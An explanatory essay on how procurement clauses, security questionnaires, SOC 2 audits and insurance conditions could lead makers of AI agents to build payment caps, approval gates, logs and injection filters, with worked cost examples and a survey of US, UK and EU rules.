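Exempting small companies altogether would protect competition but put third parties at risk, since a five-person firm's agent can send false payment instructions as easily as a bank's. A rule could instead depend on what the agent can do, whoever sells it. An agent that only drafts replies might need very little, while one that can move money would need a payment cap and a log. To help small firms compete, a government could fund a free, tested version of the cap and log, which would cost far less than having every firm build and certify its own.

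## Procurement rules and insurance conditions

A government can also get a control built by requiring it in contracts for the software it buys. It buys enough to influence what sellers offer, and it can add the requirement without waiting for a new law. Insurers can similarly require controls of companies that want cover. Neither can do much about a deployer that sells nothing to the state and carries no insurance.

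### How one contract can pay for a control

Suppose a payment cap that works with every major bank costs €2 million to build and almost nothing to supply to one more customer. Ordinary buyers would together pay €1.2 million for it, so nobody builds it. A ministry then offers an extra €1 million to a seller whose agents include the cap. The seller builds it because revenue from the cap would now be €2.2 million, which is more than it costs to build.

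The ministry gets the cap for half of what it cost to build, and could have got it for a little over €800,000. Even that may be more than the cap is worth to the ministry. Suppose the cap would save the ministry €700,000 and protect strangers from another €300,000 of losses. With the €1.2 million from ordinary buyers, the benefits come to €2.2 million, which is more than the cap costs to build, so the country gains from building it. An official who looks only at the ministry's budget would still refuse to pay over €800,000 to save €700,000. A purchasing rule for all ministries can overcome this if whoever writes it counts the losses that strangers would avoid.

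The seller also has to trust the promise. If there is a one-in-five chance that the ministry will drop the requirement before it pays, the contract is worth €800,000 on average. That brings expected revenue to exactly €2 million, so the seller has nothing to gain. A government that keeps changing its purchasing rules therefore has to pay more for the same control.

Ordinary buyers will probably get the cap too, because the seller needs their money. A control that slows people down is more likely to stay in a separate government edition, like the ones Microsoft and OpenAI already sell.

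### What American agencies ask for

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of other US agencies, has an AI contract clause, which the law firm Wiley describes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Since 19 October 2026, the clause has explicitly covered purchases of chatbots, agentic systems and similar products when government data goes into the model or comes out of it. A contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours. Where compliance depends on how an agency sets up the product, the contractor must give the agency the guidance and technical means to comply.

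The clause also overrides any conflicting terms of service, so here the provider has to accept the buyer's terms.

Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the government may run its own automated tests of a model, including safety tests, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a change that materially weakens the product's guardrails, during which an agent that handles invoices could make many bad payments. Most of these duties protect data, so a maker could comply with all of them and its agent could still pay a fraudster $50,000.

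Even a buyer as large as GSA had to negotiate. Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities in general. After companies objected, GSA published a revised version in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision capped what a contractor might owe for decommissioning a system and gave contractors a chance to fix problems before GSA ended a contract for cause.

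The final clause drops most of the language on "unbiased AI principles", which came from a 2025 executive order. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, reports that the data company Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, an industry group, still thinks parts of it could keep technology companies out of the public market. If companies stay out, government demand will have less effect on what they build.

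The clause is a *class deviation*, an exception to GSA's normal regulations that lasts until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a formal rule. A seller deciding whether to spend €2 million cannot be sure which will happen.

White House policy is more general. In April 2025 the president's budget office replaced two 2024 memoranda with M-25-21, on using AI, and M-25-22, on buying it. M-25-21 requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, monitor them and arrange suitable human oversight. High-impact systems would probably include an agent that decides benefit claims but not one that pays routine invoices. M-25-22 deals mostly with data, competition and dependence on a single seller.

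FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services for federal agencies, has treated AI mainly as another cloud service. In August 2025 it set criteria for giving some AI products priority, aimed at conversational AI for everyday use by federal staff (FedRAMP, 2025). To qualify, a product needs single sign-on, access rules based on employees' roles, and a guarantee that customers' data stays separate. These features determine who can use a chatbot and where their data goes, but they don't limit what an agent does with its tools.

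A product also needs evidence of demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. Combining agencies' demand helps when no single contract would pay for the work. It also favours sellers that already have government customers, and the first product on the list was ChatGPT Enterprise.

FedRAMP's list of changes up to mid-November 2026 has no entry specific to agents (FedRAMP, 2026). Two entries could still help someone buying an agent. Product pages now show which outside services a product depends on and whether FedRAMP has certified them, so an agency might discover that an agent relies on an uncertified service. FedRAMP also tests the mailboxes that sellers keep for security messages every quarter, so it checks at least one of their promises directly. In January 2025, it took down its earlier framework for prioritizing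 emerging technology after President Trump rescinded several of his predecessor's orders.

Mahmood quotes the 2026 defence authorisation act, which requires the Pentagon to adopt an AI security policy that covers prompt injection, among other threats, and to set security requirements for contractors. But the act sets no specific timetable for the contractor requirements. They will apply only to companies that sell to the Pentagon, which no longer include every leading AI developer.

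### Purchasing in Britain and the EU

PPN 017, a British central government procurement note from February 2025, gives departments optional questions about whether a bidder used AI to write its tender or will use it to deliver the service. A department can learn from the answers that an agent is involved, but bidders don't have to show what limits the agent.

In March 2025, a group of EU public buyers supported by the European Commission published updated model contract clauses for AI. The version for high-risk systems covers logs and human oversight. The clauses are voluntary, but a city that used them could get both controls by contract before the AI Act's own duties for such systems start, in December 2027 at the earliest. Inside Government Contracts, a law-firm blog, also describes a proposed Cloud and AI Development Act with "sovereignty" requirements for cloud services that public bodies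 buy. Those requirements would mainly affect which companies can sell to them.

| Rule | What bears on agents | What is more general | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA clause | Names agentic systems; notice of weaker guardrails; right to test and suspend | Data protection, duties on subcontractors | In force as a class deviation |
| White House memoranda | Testing and oversight of high-impact uses | Data, competition, dependence on one seller | In force; replaced 2024 memoranda |
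| FedRAMP | No agent controls in its criteria for AI priority | Sign-on, access by role, data separation | In force; earlier priority framework withdrawn |
| 2026 defence act | Policy on prompt injection | Contractors' cyber and physical security | Law passed; no timetable for contractor standards |
| British PPN 017 | Disclosure of AI use | Tender transparency | Optional |
| EU model clauses | Logs and human oversight for high-risk systems | Data and documentation | Voluntary |

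### Security questionnaires and SOC 2 reports

Private companies can copy government clauses, although few have GSA's bargaining power. In *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, Zava (2026) recommends copying GSA's combination of notice before a model changes, access to the replacement and time to test it. The manufacturer could then test the new model on a set of fraudulent invoices before the old one is withdrawn. This is one writer's advice, and it is unclear whether many companies have followed it.

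A more common approach is to send the seller a questionnaire. Large buyers often ask hundreds of questions on topics such as encryption, backups and staff training. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes a standard set of questions so that sellers can answer once for many customers, and in 2025 it added a set for AI. A questionnaire can create demand at little expense, because a seller that has to answer "no" to fifty customers has a good reason to build the missing control.

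But the seller fills in the form, and a buyer with 300 suppliers can hardly check every answer. Several companies sell AI tools that draft the answers. A question like "Do you require human approval for sensitive actions?" also lets the seller decide what counts as sensitive. The manufacturer would learn more by asking for a log of a payment that the approval gate stopped, or by attempting such a payment itself during a trial. It could also write the most important answers into the contract, so that a false answer has consequences.

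For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines the seller's controls under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the seller can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, usually several months. For example, it might pick 25 former employees and check whether each lost access on time.

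The SOC 2 criteria are broad, and the seller decides which controls to use to meet them. If the maker of an invoice agent lists approval of payments above $10,000 as one of its controls, the auditor can test a sample of those approvals. If the maker doesn't list that control, it may still get a clean report, because no criterion specifically requires an approval gate or an injection filter. The seller also chooses and pays the auditor, a problem SOC 2 shares with many certificates.

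Two parts of the report matter especially for agents. One lists controls that the seller expects its customers to operate, such as restricting access to the product. The other identifies outside companies whose controls the audit doesn't cover, which may include the cloud platform and the model provider. The invoice agent could therefore get a clean report that depends on the manufacturer having set the agent's permissions correctly and doesn't cover the controls of the company that trained the model.

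SOC 2 is good evidence that buyers can create demand for an audit. American law does not generally require software companies to get a SOC 2 audit, yet many pay for one because customers ask. If large customers also insisted that the report cover payment caps and agent logs, sellers would probably have their auditors test those controls.

### How an insurer can change a deployer's decision

An insurer can make a control worth buying by charging less for cover if the customer installs it. The manufacturer declined an approval gate that cost $40,000 a year and would have prevented $30,000 a year of its own losses and $25,000 of its customers'. Suppose it has a policy that covers both kinds of loss. The gate would then save the insurer $55,000 a year in claims, so the insurer could offer a $45,000 discount for installing it. The manufacturer would gain $5,000 a year after paying for the gate,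 and the insurer would gain $10,000.

This works only if the manufacturer is legally liable for its customers' losses, because insurance only passes on the cost of liability that already exists. Without that liability, the insurer saves just $30,000 and can't afford a discount that pays for the gate. If there is no discount, full cover gives the manufacturer less reason to buy the gate than it had before, since it no longer bears even its own $30,000.

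Insurers can also set conditions. Policies against payment fraud often require a company to confirm a change of bank details by calling the supplier on a number already on file. This is effectively an approval gate, and a manufacturer that let its agent skip the call might lose its cover. An insurer may also dispute a claim if the policy covers fraud in which someone deceives an *employee* but the fraudster deceived only software.

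Insurance conditions have the same weakness as questionnaires, because insurers often rely on what the applicant tells them. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked an American court to cancel a cyber policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer. The manufacturer had said that it required a second login step for access to important systems. After a ransomware attack, Travelers alleged that only the firewall had this protection. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. Such cases may encourage other applicants to answer more carefully, but canceling a policy after an attack leaves no insurance money for anyone the attack harmed.

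### Little data and shared failures

To set a fair discount for an injection filter, an insurer has to know how many claims the filter prevents. If 2% of deployers have a serious incident each year, an insurer would need about 19,000 policy-years of data to estimate that rate to within a tenth of its value, before it could estimate a particular filter's effect. Anderson and Moore set out the argument that insurers build up such data over time and can then value risks more accurately. For agents, older records may be of little use because the models, tools and attacks will have changed.

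A harder problem is that many customers may suffer a loss at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million claim each year. It expects to pay €10 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, it will pay more than €20 million only about once in 600 years.

Now suppose that all 1,000 customers use the same model, and the only danger is a single attack that would hit them all and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average cost is still €10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and €1 billion in a bad one, so it has to keep €1 billion available. If each euro of extra capital costs 8 cents a year, the reserves for this attack add about €79,000 to each policy, compared with about €800 when claims are unrelated. That is nearly eight times the expected claim. Few customers would pay that much, so the insurer is more likely to cap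 its payments or exclude the risk.

Anderson and Moore draw on Böhme and Kataria, who distinguish locally correlated failures from globally correlated ones. If the manufacturer gives all its agents too much access, they may all fail together, but other companies' agents need not. An insurer can spread that risk over many customers, but it can't spread the risk of an injection that works on the world's most popular model. Anderson and Moore also doubted that Microsoft could buy insurance if the law made it responsible for flaws in its software, and a leading model provider might have the same difficulty.

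An insurer can make this problem worse by requiring every policyholder to use the same control. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If every policyholder had to install one approved injection filter, ordinary claims might fall, but a single flaw in the filter could cause more claims than the insurer could pay. Accepting several filters would be safer, as would requiring payment caps, which limit each customer's loss whichever model fails.

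Insurers can cover some risks even when losses are correlated. Anderson and Moore called the market for cyber-insurance underdeveloped in 2006, but by 2024 insurers were collecting roughly $15 billion a year in cyber-insurance premiums, according to the reinsurer Munich Re. They made the market workable partly by limiting their exposure. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's of London has required its members to exclude some losses from state-backed cyberattacks.

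### AI exclusions and AI policies

Some insurers are starting to limit their exposure to AI in the same way. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Insurers can use them to remove injury, property damage and certain other harms caused by generative AI from a company's general liability policy. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion that removes claims based on any use of AI from policies that cover directors and professional errors.

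These exclusions might not affect the fraudulent ServiceNow invoice. General liability policies don't usually cover a purely financial loss like that, so the manufacturer would claim under a crime or cyber policy instead. Some cyber insurers explicitly cover some AI-related losses rather than excluding them. In 2024 the insurer Coalition added wording to confirm that its American policies cover payment fraud that uses deepfakes and security failures caused by AI.

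An exclusion may persuade a cautious company to keep its agent away from dangerous work, or to buy separate cover. A company that carries on without cover has a stronger reason to prevent losses, but its victims may be worse off if it can't pay them. An exclusion for all uses of AI applies no matter what controls a company has, so it doesn't encourage the company to install a particular one. A narrower exclusion for payments made without a person's approval would be more useful.

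Insurers that sell dedicated AI policies can make cover depend on test results. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering AI liability cover through Lloyd's in 2025 and assesses a system before insuring it. The company behind AIUC-1 uses the AIUC-1 certificate in a similar way. Such insurers have a reason to test strictly, but an insurer that covers only agents that pass hard tests may have few customers and will be slow to gather the loss data it needs.

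### What Cyber Essentials can tell us

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is a useful test of such demands because it combines a government purchasing rule with insurance. Since 2014, it has offered companies a certificate for five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. For the ordinary certificate, a company answers questions and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the company's systems. Central government requires a certificate for some contracts, such as those that involve sensitive personal information. Small British organisations also get a modest amount of cyber insurance if they certify the whole organisation.

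The British government reports that organisations with the controls make 92% fewer insurance claims, but careful firms are more likely to certify and would have made fewer claims anyway. Suppose certification prevents no claims, and careful firms make a claim in 1% of years and careless firms in 5%. If 90% of certified firms are careful but only 20% of uncertified firms are, the claim rate is 1.4% for certified firms and 4.2% for uncertified ones, so certified firms still make 67% fewer claims.

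Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole 92% difference. In this example, it could produce a difference of at most 80%, even if every certified firm were careful and every other firm careless. Certified firms could also differ in size or industry, so the 92% figure is a poor estimate of how much the controls help, though it is hard to believe they do nothing.

Researchers at Lancaster University avoided the selection problem in 2015 by checking the controls against 200 known software flaws. The controls fully or partly dealt with nearly all of them. This is good evidence that the controls can stop common attacks from the internet if companies apply them properly. It is much weaker evidence about how well they work for agents, because a fully updated agent can still pay a fraudulent invoice that came through the firewall as ordinary email.

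Purchasing rules could provide better evidence of whether certification reduces insurance claims. A firm that certifies only to keep a contract is less likely to be unusually careful than one that certifies voluntarily, so researchers could compare its claims before and after certification with those of similar suppliers that never had to certify. A government introducing a rule for agents could get even better evidence by requiring payment caps from a randomly chosen half of its suppliers in the first year and from the rest in the second. Like a trial of an injection filter, this could need thousands of firms, so several ministries would probably have to run it together.
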